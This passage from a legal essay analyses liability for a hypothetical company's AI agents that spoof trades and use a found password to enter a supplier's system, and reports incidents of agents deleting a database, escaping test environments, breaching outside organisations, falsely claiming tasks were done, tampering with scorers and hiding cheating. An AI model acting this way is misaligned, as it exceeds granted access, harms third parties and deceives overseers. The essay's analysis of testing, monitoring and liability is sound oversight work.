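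A rule that ignored purpose would have to rely on some measurable feature of the orders, and any such feature would catch innocent traders. On the figures from Coscia's trial, a ban on withdrawing large orders within a second would have caught nearly all of his and up to 35 per cent of those from other high-frequency traders. Some of those traders were probably market makers who withdrew a quote because the price had moved. If that became illegal, market makers would quote for smaller amounts or charge more, which would make trading more expensive for ordinary investors.

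Strict liability works better where a breach is easy to define. US law prohibits a futures trader from paying more than the lowest price on offer in certain markets, and the CFTC reads this ban as requiring no intent. Anyone can check for a breach by comparing the price paid with the lowest offer. Even so, the CFTC said it didn't plan to pursue an individual over a single, purely accidental trade.

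The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends state-of-mind requirements on economic grounds. It criticises a US Senate bill that would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities laws, by deeming the providers to have the necessary state of mind unless they had taken reasonable preventive steps. The Cato Institute argues that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For a securities firm using a general-purpose model, that is probably the firm, which has a compliance team and knows what it is using the model for. The argument is a fairly persuasive defence of developers, but it helps deployers much less, because Calder was also better placed than its developer to look at Calder's orders.

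Much of the disagreement arises because the law uses intent both to tell fake bids from genuine ones and to tell guilty traders from unlucky ones. With a human trader, the same evidence usually settles both questions. With an agent, a court can often tell from the trading pattern that the bids were fake while learning nothing about the treasurer's intent. Honest market makers need the first distinction, and they would keep it under a rule that required proof only of a spoofing pattern and the deployer's carelessness. Fletcher's criticism is therefore strongest against the second use of intent, at least in civil cases, where prison is not a possible penalty.

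### The charges against Calder

Calder's agent trades shares, so the spoofing offence in the futures statute doesn't apply. A prosecutor could instead charge federal securities fraud, under the same statute used to convict Coscia of commodities fraud. That crime requires fraudulent intent, and on the original facts nobody at Calder had any. The Exchange Act's specific ban on manipulating share prices doesn't help the prosecutor either, because it requires a purpose of inducing others to trade.

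The SEC could allege recklessness under Rule 10b-5. It would probably lose if it could show only that the deployer had left a log unread. Its case would be much stronger if the deployer had ignored the log after the engineer's warning or after a return too good to be explained.

The SEC's most promising charge is negligence under section 17(a)(3). Suppose the agent spoofs 40 times a day for 250 trading days, or 10,000 rounds, and in each round sells 100 shares for four cents more per share than it otherwise would have. The buyers overpay by $4 a round, or $40,000 over the year. The SEC could argue that this was a course of business that operated as a deceit on purchasers, and that a reasonable company would have checked its trades at least once during that time. It could ask a court to take away the $40,000 and add a penalty.

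Section 17(a) applies only to sellers, as the Court noted in *Aaron*. Suppose the agent also learned the reverse trick of placing fake sell orders, buying at the lower price and cancelling the orders. It would then be deceiving sellers, but section 17(a)(3) protects purchasers. If $25,000 of the $40,000 came from pushing prices up and $15,000 from pushing them down, the SEC could probably recover only the $25,000 without proving scienter, even though the treasurer was equally careless about both.

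The traders who lost money would have a harder case than the SEC. Lower courts have mostly refused to let investors sue under section 17(a), so the traders would have to sue under Rule 10b-5, which requires scienter, and meet the strong-inference test. They might also seek recovery from Calder's broker, since the SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers to control the orders they send to exchanges, but that rule is mainly for the SEC to enforce.

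Calder's liability changes once someone in charge understands the log. If the treasurer reads it at the end of March, when the agent has made $10,000, and leaves the agent on, the other $30,000 comes from trades that Calder knew were deceptive. Investors who traded after that date would have a real claim, and prosecutors could charge a person. If the treasurer never reads the log, the SEC has only a negligence case, which covers half of the agent's possible tricks.

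## Tort: foreseeable harm instead of knowledge

Calder's treasurer could answer most of the securities charges by saying nobody knew about the spoofing. That answer is much weaker for the warehouse login, because the supplier would probably sue in negligence, and a negligence claimant doesn't have to prove what the defendant knew or wanted.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) lists the elements of negligence. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, and the breach must have caused the claimant harm. People generally owe a duty to anyone their conduct might physically injure. Courts are less willing to recognise a duty when the only harm is lost money, which is a problem for the supplier.

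The comparison with a reasonable person goes back to *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case from 1837. Menlove built a haystack close to his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire by itself, but he said he would chance it. It did, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had used his best judgment and shouldn't suffer for lacking the highest intelligence. The court refused to let the standard vary with each person's judgment. In the same way, Calder's managers can't defend themselves by saying they understand gloves and not software.

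Knowledge can still make a deployer's position worse, because a warning can raise the standard of care. If an engineer reports that the operations agent has been trying old passwords, a court will ask what a reasonable company would have done after hearing that. A company gains little by refusing to look for such problems, since ignorance can't lower the standard and failing to look may itself be the breach.

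### The kind of harm and the way it happens

The leading case on foreseeability is the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (U.K.) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound* after the ship. The crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Two days later, molten metal from the wharf set fire to floating cotton waste, which ignited the oil, and the wharf burned.

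The trial judge found that the ship's charterers could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the slipways, as it did. Under an English decision from 1921, a careless defendant had to pay for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. Simonds (1961), delivering the Privy Council's judgment, rejected that rule. The damage had to be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen", so the charterers didn't have to pay for the fire.

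In the Privy Council's *Miller Steamship Company, Pty., Ltd. v. Overseas Tankship (U.K.), Ltd* (1966), the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire sued separately and won, because their evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a small but real risk of fire. A reasonable person doesn't ignore such a risk when removing it costs nothing.

The kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens usually doesn't have to be. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The boy won because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion wasn't. A worker lost a fairly similar case, *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), after a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals. A splash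 was foreseeable, but an unexpected reaction made the liquid erupt and burn him.

These results are hard to reconcile unless the judges described the harm at different levels of detail. Calder's lawyers would describe the harm in its case narrowly, as an ordering agent using a stranger's password to move an order up a queue. The supplier would describe it as an agent entering a system without permission. A sensible way to choose between these descriptions is to look at the precaution the defendant left out. Limiting the passwords an agent can use protects against unauthorised access in general, so the supplier's description is better. American courts often reach a similar result by asking whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless.

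Herbosch applies the same rule to AI. He argues that unpredictable behaviour doesn't defeat a negligence claim, because only the category of harm must be foreseeable. But he relies partly on current systems being limited to specific tasks, so that their errors lead to obvious harms such as a wrong analysis or a car crash. Many agents are no longer limited in this way. An agent with a browser, an email archive and some passwords can do much of what a clerk can do at a desk, so its task is a poor guide to the harm it might cause, and its access is a better one. Calder could have listed the systems and passwords the agent could reach and asked what an unscrupulous clerk could do with them.

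### Whether a novel route breaks the causal chain

An event that comes between the defendant's carelessness and the harm is an *intervening cause*, and it can release the defendant from liability. Simonds discusses *Sharp v Powell*, in which a man washed a van in the street during a severe frost. Ice had blocked the drain, so the water spread and froze, and a horse slipped on it and broke its leg. The defendant wasn't liable because there was no evidence that he knew about the blocked drain.

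A defendant can still be liable for harm that came about in a strange way. In *Kinsman Transit* (1964), a badly moored ship broke loose on an icy river in Buffalo and knocked another ship loose. Both drifted into a drawbridge that the city had failed to raise in time, and the wreckage and ice dammed the river and flooded the land upstream. A federal appeals court held those responsible for the first ship liable for the flooding, even though nobody could have predicted that sequence of events, because a runaway ship on such a river could foreseeably do damage of that general sort.

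A deployer could argue that its agent's choice of an unlawful route was an intervening cause. California's AB 316 blocks most versions of this argument, and the argument is weak elsewhere too. An intervening cause normally comes from outside what the defendant started, and Calder started the agent, gave it the goal and supplied the old emails. Even a stranger's deliberate crime doesn't break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a caretaker who carelessly leaves a building unlocked can't shift all the blame to the burglar.

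Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, describes such harm as "AI-mediated" instead of caused by AI. She thinks the main difficulty is that many people contribute to the result. But courts already face this difficulty when they divide losses between several careless parties.

Opacity helps the deployer more when a court asks whether the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. If an agent does its damage in a few seconds, a person who reads the log every evening can't stop it. A claimant who complains only that nobody read the log may therefore lose, even if the deployer was careless. The claimant would do better to argue that the deployer should have limited the agent's access.

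### How much care is enough

Nobody has to remove every foreseeable risk regardless of cost. The best-known test of how much to spend on precautions comes from Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* The attendant on a barge in New York Harbor left it one afternoon. Early the next afternoon, a tug's crew adjusted the ropes holding its row of barges and failed to secure them properly. The barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the unattended one. Nearby tugs with pumps could have saved it, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank.

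Judge Hand compared the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

Suppose an unmonitored agent has a 5 per cent chance of doing $10 million of harm in a year. Monitoring costs $100,000 and reduces that chance to 1 per cent.

| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
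| Chance of harm | 5% | 1% |
| Expected harm | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of monitoring | $0 | $100,000 |
| Total | $500,000 | $200,000 |

Monitoring reduces expected harm by $400,000, four times what it costs, so leaving it out is negligent. P must be the reduction in probability, 4 percentage points, because monitoring still leaves a 1 per cent risk. If a second reviewer would cut that risk to half a per cent for another $80,000, expected harm would fall by only $50,000, so a careful company could do without one.

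Real companies seldom have such figures. With the same loss and cost, monitoring is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by at least 1 percentage point, and a company that has never tested its agent may not know whether the reduction is 4 points or 0.4. Hand's own reasoning was less numerical than his formula. He wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison" and required an attendant only during daylight working hours, unless there was a good excuse for being away. The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so other people's carelessness was foreseeable. By the same reasoning, an agent with access to somebody's live database needs closer monitoring than one that drafts menus.

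Herbosch warns of "alert fatigue", in which people who override warnings all day stop noticing the important ones. He argues that when nobody can usefully supervise an agent, a court should look at the decision to use it and to keep using it. A deployer therefore can't escape liability by choosing an agent that is impossible to supervise.

### What deployers can foresee after 2026

Courts judge foreseeability as of the time of the defendant's conduct, so this year's incidents have changed what a deployer can be expected to foresee. The most useful comparison for Calder is PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted the company's live database in April, because the agent was doing routine commercial work. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. He had created an access token to manage web domains, and he says he had no idea that it also allowed deletion.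 The agent found that token. The hosting company kept the backups in the same place as the data, so one command erased both. The next morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and that PocketOS eventually recovered the data. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. He has an interest in blaming his suppliers, but claimants can also use his argument against deployers. If ordinary access controls would have prevented the deletion, they can point to a specific precaution that somebody left out.

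The other first-hand accounts come from developers that were testing their own models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment before breaking into Hugging Face in July, partly by using stolen credentials. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that, a day before OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the breach, it described a separate incident in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

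OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. In a negligence case, a claimant could argue that a reasonable company would have passed the warning on. The claimant would not have to prove that any one person understood the whole danger.

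Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during those runs. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. They got in by basic means such as weak passwords. One model kept going after recognising that a target was real, while a newer one stopped. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic wrote that checking internet access beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

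Calder could fairly reply that these were security tests, in which developers had told models to break into systems and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordering agent would do the same. But nobody had told the PocketOS agent to attack anything. When it met an obstacle, it looked for a credential and used it, much as Calder's agent did. A wholesaler that gave an agent old emails full of passwords in 2024 could plausibly say that nobody had thought of this risk. By the autumn of 2026, that would be a poor excuse for a company whose agent had access to other people's passwords.

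Asking the agent what it has done is not an adequate check. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts and control of their own virtual machines. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. One agent disabled its own email program to try to protect a secret, but didn't properly check that the secret was gone.

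Stan (2026) writes in *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* that no one can yet say who is liable for such a break-in. Courts haven't decided a case like this, but the usual test of foreseeable harm would apply to the company that ran the agent. The harder questions are likely to be whether that company owed the victim a duty and how much of the loss it should bear.

### Where knowledge still matters in tort

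An *intentional tort*, such as battery, requires the defendant to have wanted a result or to have known it was substantially certain. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair as a woman was about to sit down, and she broke her hip. The battery claim depended on whether he knew she was about to sit there. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the standard American summary, would limit such knowledge to harm to a particular person or a small group. Under that limit, a deployer who is almost certain that one of its agent's next thousand runs will hurt somebody would not have intended the injury.

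*Negligent entrustment* means giving something dangerous to a person who is unfit to use it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. Some American states require the owner to have actually known that the driver was unfit. The older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* also covers an owner who had "reason to know", meaning that the owner already had facts pointing to the danger. Other states use "should have known", which can also cover facts the owner would have discovered by checking. A court would have to extend this tort to cover a company that gives passwords to software, since software isn't a person, and it would have little reason to do so because ordinary negligence already covers a careless handover. The tort might be more useful against a developer that licensed a powerful agent to a customer it knew to be reckless.

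Knowledge can also affect how much a claimant recovers, because courts can award *punitive damages* on top of compensation to punish a defendant. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. A company owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault, for example by knowingly keeping on a dangerous employee or approving what the employee did. A director who read about one unauthorised login and left the agent's access unchanged might meet that standard, but a manager who carelessly failed to check would not.

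### Agents and animals

The common law has long had rules for useful things that act on their own, such as animals. The keeper of a tiger is liable for injuries it causes, however strong the cage. The keeper of a domestic animal was strictly liable only if they knew that this particular animal had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. Lawyers called this knowledge *scienter*, the word that securities lawyers now use for intent to deceive. The popular name, the "one free bite" rule, is a little misleading, because an owner who had seen a dog lunge at visitors could have the necessary knowledge before it bit anybody.

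Applied to agents, the rule would make a deployer strictly liable once it learned that its agent had a habit of using other people's passwords. This has some appeal because the deployer could keep a useful agent after a warning but would have to pay for any repetition, and victims wouldn't need to argue about how much monitoring was reasonable.

The comparison with dogs fits less well when thousands of companies use copies of the same model. An incident at one company may be good evidence of how everyone else's copy will behave, whereas one spaniel's bite is little evidence of how other spaniels will. The developer may also change the model overnight, so a deployer's knowledge can go out of date in a way that a dog owner's usually doesn't. And if most agents that get stuck will use a password they happen to find, the tendency isn't unusual for their kind, so the traditional rule wouldn't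 cover it.

English law addresses that last difficulty. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), a group of frightened horses bolted from their field onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The House of Lords held the keepers strictly liable even though bolting is normal for frightened horses, because the Animals Act 1971 also covers dangerous behaviour that is normal only in particular circumstances, if the keeper knows about it. An agent that behaves well until something blocks its way would fit that description of dangerous behaviour.

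Still, animal law gives little support for making liability depend on knowledge. From 2006, New York's highest court allowed people injured by domestic animals to sue only if the owner knew or should have known of the animal's dangerous tendency, so ordinary carelessness wasn't enough. In *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025), a case about a dog that bit a postal worker, the court abandoned that restriction and allowed negligence claims as well. California's dog-bite statute goes further, making owners liable even if the dog has never bitten anyone and they had no reason to suspect that it would.

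### The developer and product liability

Calder uses the operations agent but doesn't sell it, so a claim that the agent is a defective product would normally be against the developer. Herbosch explains that developers can also be liable for negligence, because they have a duty to build reliable software and give users adequate instructions. In product liability, the claimant instead has to show that the agent was a product, that the developer sold it and that a defect caused the harm. American law has not always treated software as a product, especially when a company supplies it as a service, but Herbosch expects courts to treat agents as products.

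One harmful mistake doesn't make an agent defective. Some American courts ask whether the agent was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to Hand's test. For the operations agent, the alternative could be a version that asks a person before using any password it wasn't given. If that version cost little and worked nearly as well, the supplier would have a good argument that the design was defective. Herbosch also suggests treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a developer is normally liable even if it was careful. That would help less here, because an agent can learn to get round obstacles from perfectly accurate data.

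In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier ones. A claimant doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

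A deployer can also become liable under the directive if it substantially modifies an agent outside the developer's control and then puts it on the market or into service. Retraining an agent to be more aggressive might count as a substantial modification, but giving it an ordinary goal surely wouldn't.

The directive still would not help Calder's supplier, because only natural persons can claim compensation under it. They can claim only for injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A European company harmed by a deployer's agent must therefore rely mainly on national tort law.

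### When reasonable care can't remove the risk

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. In the figures used for Hand's formula, the company that pays for monitoring still has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 million of harm. If that happens, the company has still taken reasonable care, so the victims bear the whole loss, although they never chose to use the agent and made no money from it.

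Negligence liability can also encourage companies to use too many agents. Suppose each agent earns its deployer $60,000 a year after monitoring costs but still causes $100,000 a year in expected harm. Each one leaves society $40,000 a year worse off, but a careful deployer doesn't have to pay for the harm and so has a reason to add more.

Following Herbosch's point about the decision to use an agent, a court could treat giving up the agent as a precaution that costs $60,000 and avoids $100,000 of harm, which would make using it negligent. This argument works in theory, but the claimant would need to prove how much the agent was worth to the deployer. Judges are also reluctant to find a company careless simply for carrying on an ordinary business activity.

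Another reply is that people already bear the risks that remain even when humans take care. Some patients die even though their doctors do everything properly, as Herbosch notes, and the doctors aren't liable. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerk it replaced, third parties may be safer than before. This reply is fair where the agent replaced a clerk, but less convincing where the agent does something no clerk would have done, such as trying thousands of passwords overnight.

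American law already has an exception for *abnormally dangerous activities*, such as blasting with explosives. Anyone who carries out such an activity is strictly liable, because it creates a serious risk of physical harm that reasonable care can't remove. But the exception doesn't apply to activities in common use. Most business agents put money and data at risk rather than physical safety, and they are becoming common, so courts probably won't extend the exception to them.

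The incidents of 2026 give the objection only partial support. On Anthropic's and Crane's own accounts, ordinary precautions could have prevented much of the harm. OpenAI's case is more troubling, because its models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. If such escapes become common, more of the harm will come from agents whose deployers took reasonable care.

### The claim over the warehouse login

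Suppose Calder's agent logged in during the autumn of 2026. Breach should be fairly easy to prove, because Calder gave the agent years of email and put no limit on the passwords it could use. If such a limit cost $500 a year and reduced the chance of a $50,000 intrusion from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, it would prevent $2,000 in expected harm, so leaving it out would be negligent. Hiring somebody for $60,000 to watch the agent all day would be an unreasonable precaution against a $50,000 intrusion.

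Causation is also straightforward, because the limit would have stopped the login. Checking the log afterwards might have helped too. The supplier didn't notice the login until Monday, so if Calder had phoned over the weekend, the supplier might not have had to shut down the system to investigate. The shutdown doesn't break the causal chain, because it is a normal response to a strange login.

Duty is the weakest element. The supplier suffered no injury or property damage, only $50,000 in lost sales, and Herbosch notes that negligence law sometimes limits recovery for purely economic loss. After the Buffalo accident, companies that had paid extra because the blocked river delayed their cargo also sued, but in 1968 the same appeals court rejected their claims as too remote. In 2019, California's highest court likewise refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover for lost trade alone.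 Without a limit of this kind, one accident could lead to an almost unlimited number of claims.

That concern is weaker here because the agent entered only the supplier's system, and the supplier was already doing business with Calder. California allows exceptions where the parties have a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), an airport restaurant could sue its landlord's building contractor for profits it lost when the work ran late, although the two had no contract. The supplier could argue that its loss was just as predictable and specific. If it has a contract with Calder that forbids unauthorised access, it may do better to sue for breach of contract, which usually doesn't require fault.

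The supplier could also try *trespass to chattels*, an intentional tort that protects movable property and that courts have extended to computers. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court required damage to the computer system or interference with how it worked. Calder's agent moved one order up a queue, and the supplier itself shut the system down. Nobody at Calder intended the login either, which also rules out punitive damages. Both claims would look stronger if a manager had read about the login, been pleased that the shipment left on time, and told the agent to do the same again next month.

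## Duties to test, monitor and constrain agents

The supplier's best evidence against Calder is a precaution that Calder left out, a limit on the passwords its agent could use. In a negligence case, a court decides after the event which precautions a reasonable company would have taken. A legislature or regulator can instead list them in advance and penalise a company for leaving one out, even if nobody has come to any harm. For AI agents, there are three such oversight duties:

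- *Testing* means trying an agent out before it does real work, in conditions where it could misbehave.
- *Monitoring* means watching what a running agent does and acting on what turns up.
- *Constraining* means setting limits that hold whatever the agent decides to do.

Financial regulators have long required all three for ordinary trading software. The case that best shows how they differ involved no AI at all.

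### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a program nobody there had meant to run. Knight was adding code to its router, the software that sends customers' orders to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one.

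When the market opened, the switch started Power Peg on the eighth server. Because of a change Knight had made in 2005, Power Peg could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes, while handling 212 small customer orders, the router traded more than 397 million shares, losing Knight an average of about $10 million a minute.

The SEC responded with its first case under Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which it had adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. The controls must block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of trades, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls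 comply with the rule.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, which involved all three duties. Knight hadn't retested Power Peg after the 2005 change, and no second technician had checked the installation. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a router error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

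The SEC didn't have to show that anyone at Knight knew about the fault. The rule requires controls, so a broker without them is in breach even if nothing goes wrong.

In Calder's case, the rule would bind the broker that handles the trading agent's orders. The broker's automatic checks would probably let most of the fake bids through, because each one is close to the market price and looks ordinary by itself. A credit limit would at least cap their size. If Calder keeps $300,000 with the broker, the broker's software should refuse a $5 million bid. The SEC also reads the rule as covering a broker's duty to look for manipulation after the trades. A broker that compared the large orders Calder placed with those that were filled should notice the spoofing within days.

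### Testing before use

A deployer has to decide what an agent must not do before testing it. The goal "maximise profit" prohibits nothing, so a tester with only that goal would mark learned spoofing as a success. Calder would have to write down, for example, that the trading agent must not place orders that aren't meant to be filled, then choose a measure that would show a breach, such as the share of large orders the agent cancels.

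EU law gives a fairly detailed model. Under a directive known as MiFID II and a supplementary regulation from 2017, investment firms that trade by algorithm must test their programs in an environment separate from the live market. The tests must show that a program doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The firm then has to release it cautiously, with caps on the number and value of its orders, and test it again before any substantial update. Firms must also run a yearly stress test with twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months. (A wholesaler that invests its own cash through an ordinary broker would probably fall outside these rules.)

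A stress test might expose a fault like Knight's, but it wouldn't reveal spoofing, which works perfectly well at normal volumes. Each of Calder's agents needs a different test:

- The trading agent needs a simulated market in which other traders respond to its bids.
- The pricing agent needs a simulated rival that cuts its price to $11 while the tester records what the agent does over the following weeks.
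- The operations agent needs a dummy ordering site that returns an error, with a working password for a dummy warehouse system somewhere in the old emails.

The first and third tests would probably have caught Calder's agents. The second is less certain, because the pricing agent learned to punish price cuts only after some weeks of live trading. Calder would have to let the agent learn in the simulation for as long, or test a copy of the live agent every month.

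A deployer breaches the duty if it skips a test that a reasonable company would have run, runs a test that could never have revealed the problem, or sees a bad result and launches anyway. Hand's comparison of cost and expected harm is a sensible way to decide which tests a reasonable company would run. A company that tested properly and found nothing has met the duty, even if the agent later spoofs.

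### What a test can reveal

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares how often agents built on different models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's design and reports results for more models.

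| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the task and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. That is quite close to what Calder's operations agent did to the supplier.

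Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its true rate could be nearly twice the published figure. But the gap between 4.1 and 62.8 per cent is too large to be due to chance. A deployer can look up such figures for free, and a company that gave the worst-scoring model access to other people's systems without further checks would find that choice hard to defend. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a reason for some caution, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

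Calder can infer very little about its other two agents from a low score. An agent can raise prices or place misleading bids without cheating on its task, because the deployer asked for higher profit. Calder would need its own tests for those behaviors.

Testing can also miss rare behaviour. To be 95 per cent confident that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 100 runs, a tester needs around 300 runs in which it never appears. For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the tester needs around 3,000. If Calder's operations agent handles 50 orders a day, or 12,500 in a working year, even a rate of 1 in 1,000 means about a dozen incidents a year.

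The tester can improve these odds by building the temptation into every run. In ordinary work, the agent may meet an error and a stray password together only once a year, but a test can put them together 300 times in an afternoon. The results show how the agent behaves when it gets stuck, and Calder can estimate separately how often it gets stuck.

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in deployment than it appears.

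### Checking a rented model from outside

Calder can't see inside the models it rents, but it controls their inputs and can record their outputs, so it can test its pricing agent without an engineer having to explain the model. It runs the agent through the same simulated month twice, changing only one thing, such as whether a rival cuts its price in the second week. If Calder repeats this enough times to average out the randomness, any consistent difference between the two sets of runs is the agent's response to the cut.

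Records that other companies keep are useful too, because the agent can't edit them. The broker's statements list every order and cancellation, and the supplier's system records who logged in. The agent's own account is much less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on security tasks, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked.

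The most valuable check may be for someone at Calder to list every system, password and account that an agent can reach and ask why it needs each one. This requires no knowledge of AI, and it would have revealed that the operations agent had access to years of email it had no need to read. Calder can also plant a dummy password that no legitimate task requires and set an alarm for any attempt to use it.

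A deployer should also ask the developer whether the trading agent learned in a market that responded to its orders, whether Calder's competitors use the same pricing agent, whether that agent learns from their data, and whether the developer will give notice before changing the model. A small customer may not get full answers, but a refusal to answer is also informative. If the developer changes the model, Calder can rerun a fixed set of its own tests and compare the results with the old ones.

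These checks won't reveal what an agent would do in a situation that nobody thought to test. A deployer like Calder could meet a duty to know what its agent can access and how it behaves when given a few obvious opportunities to break the law, but it could not meet a duty to explain its model's inner workings.

### Watching the agent at work

Monitoring requires a record of what the agent does, someone with the time and skill to read it, and a way for that person to stop the agent. Companies often have only the record. Knight, for example, had 97 emails, and Calder had a complete order log.

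The EU's trading rules require real-time alerts to reach staff within five seconds of the event that triggers them. They also require a separate automated system to check all of a firm's orders for signs of manipulation and report by the next trading day. Under these rules, someone at Calder would have heard about Tuesday's spoofing by Wednesday.

The report could be very short. The key figures at Coscia's trial were the percentage of his small orders that exchanges filled and the percentage of his large ones. Calder's treasurer could receive the same two percentages for Calder's own orders every evening and understand them without knowing anything about machine learning.

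Monitoring would have caught the pricing agent too, but only if somebody looked for the right thing. A manager who sees one sudden price cut and recovery will think nothing of it. The pattern appears when the manager puts Calder's prices next to its rivals' and notices that each of Calder's cuts follows one of theirs. (What Calder should do about it is less clear, given that Section 1 probably doesn't prohibit it.)

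Monitoring would have come too late to prevent the operations agent's login, though it could have given Calder time to warn the supplier before Monday.

A company breaches its duty to monitor an agent if nobody has the job of reading the records, if alerts go to an inbox that nobody opens, or if somebody spots a problem and the company takes weeks to respond. Missing one bad trade among thousands wouldn't normally be a breach.

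Article 26 of the EU's AI Act imposes similar duties on deployers outside finance. It covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A deployer must follow the developer's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the developer and the authorities. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

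These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

None of Calder's agents would count as high-risk, because the Act mainly addresses people's safety and fundamental rights. Its duty to keep logs would still be a useful model. A treasurer who turned off logging would breach such a duty whether the aim was to save storage or to avoid learning the truth, so nobody would have to argue about motive.

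### Limiting what the agent may do

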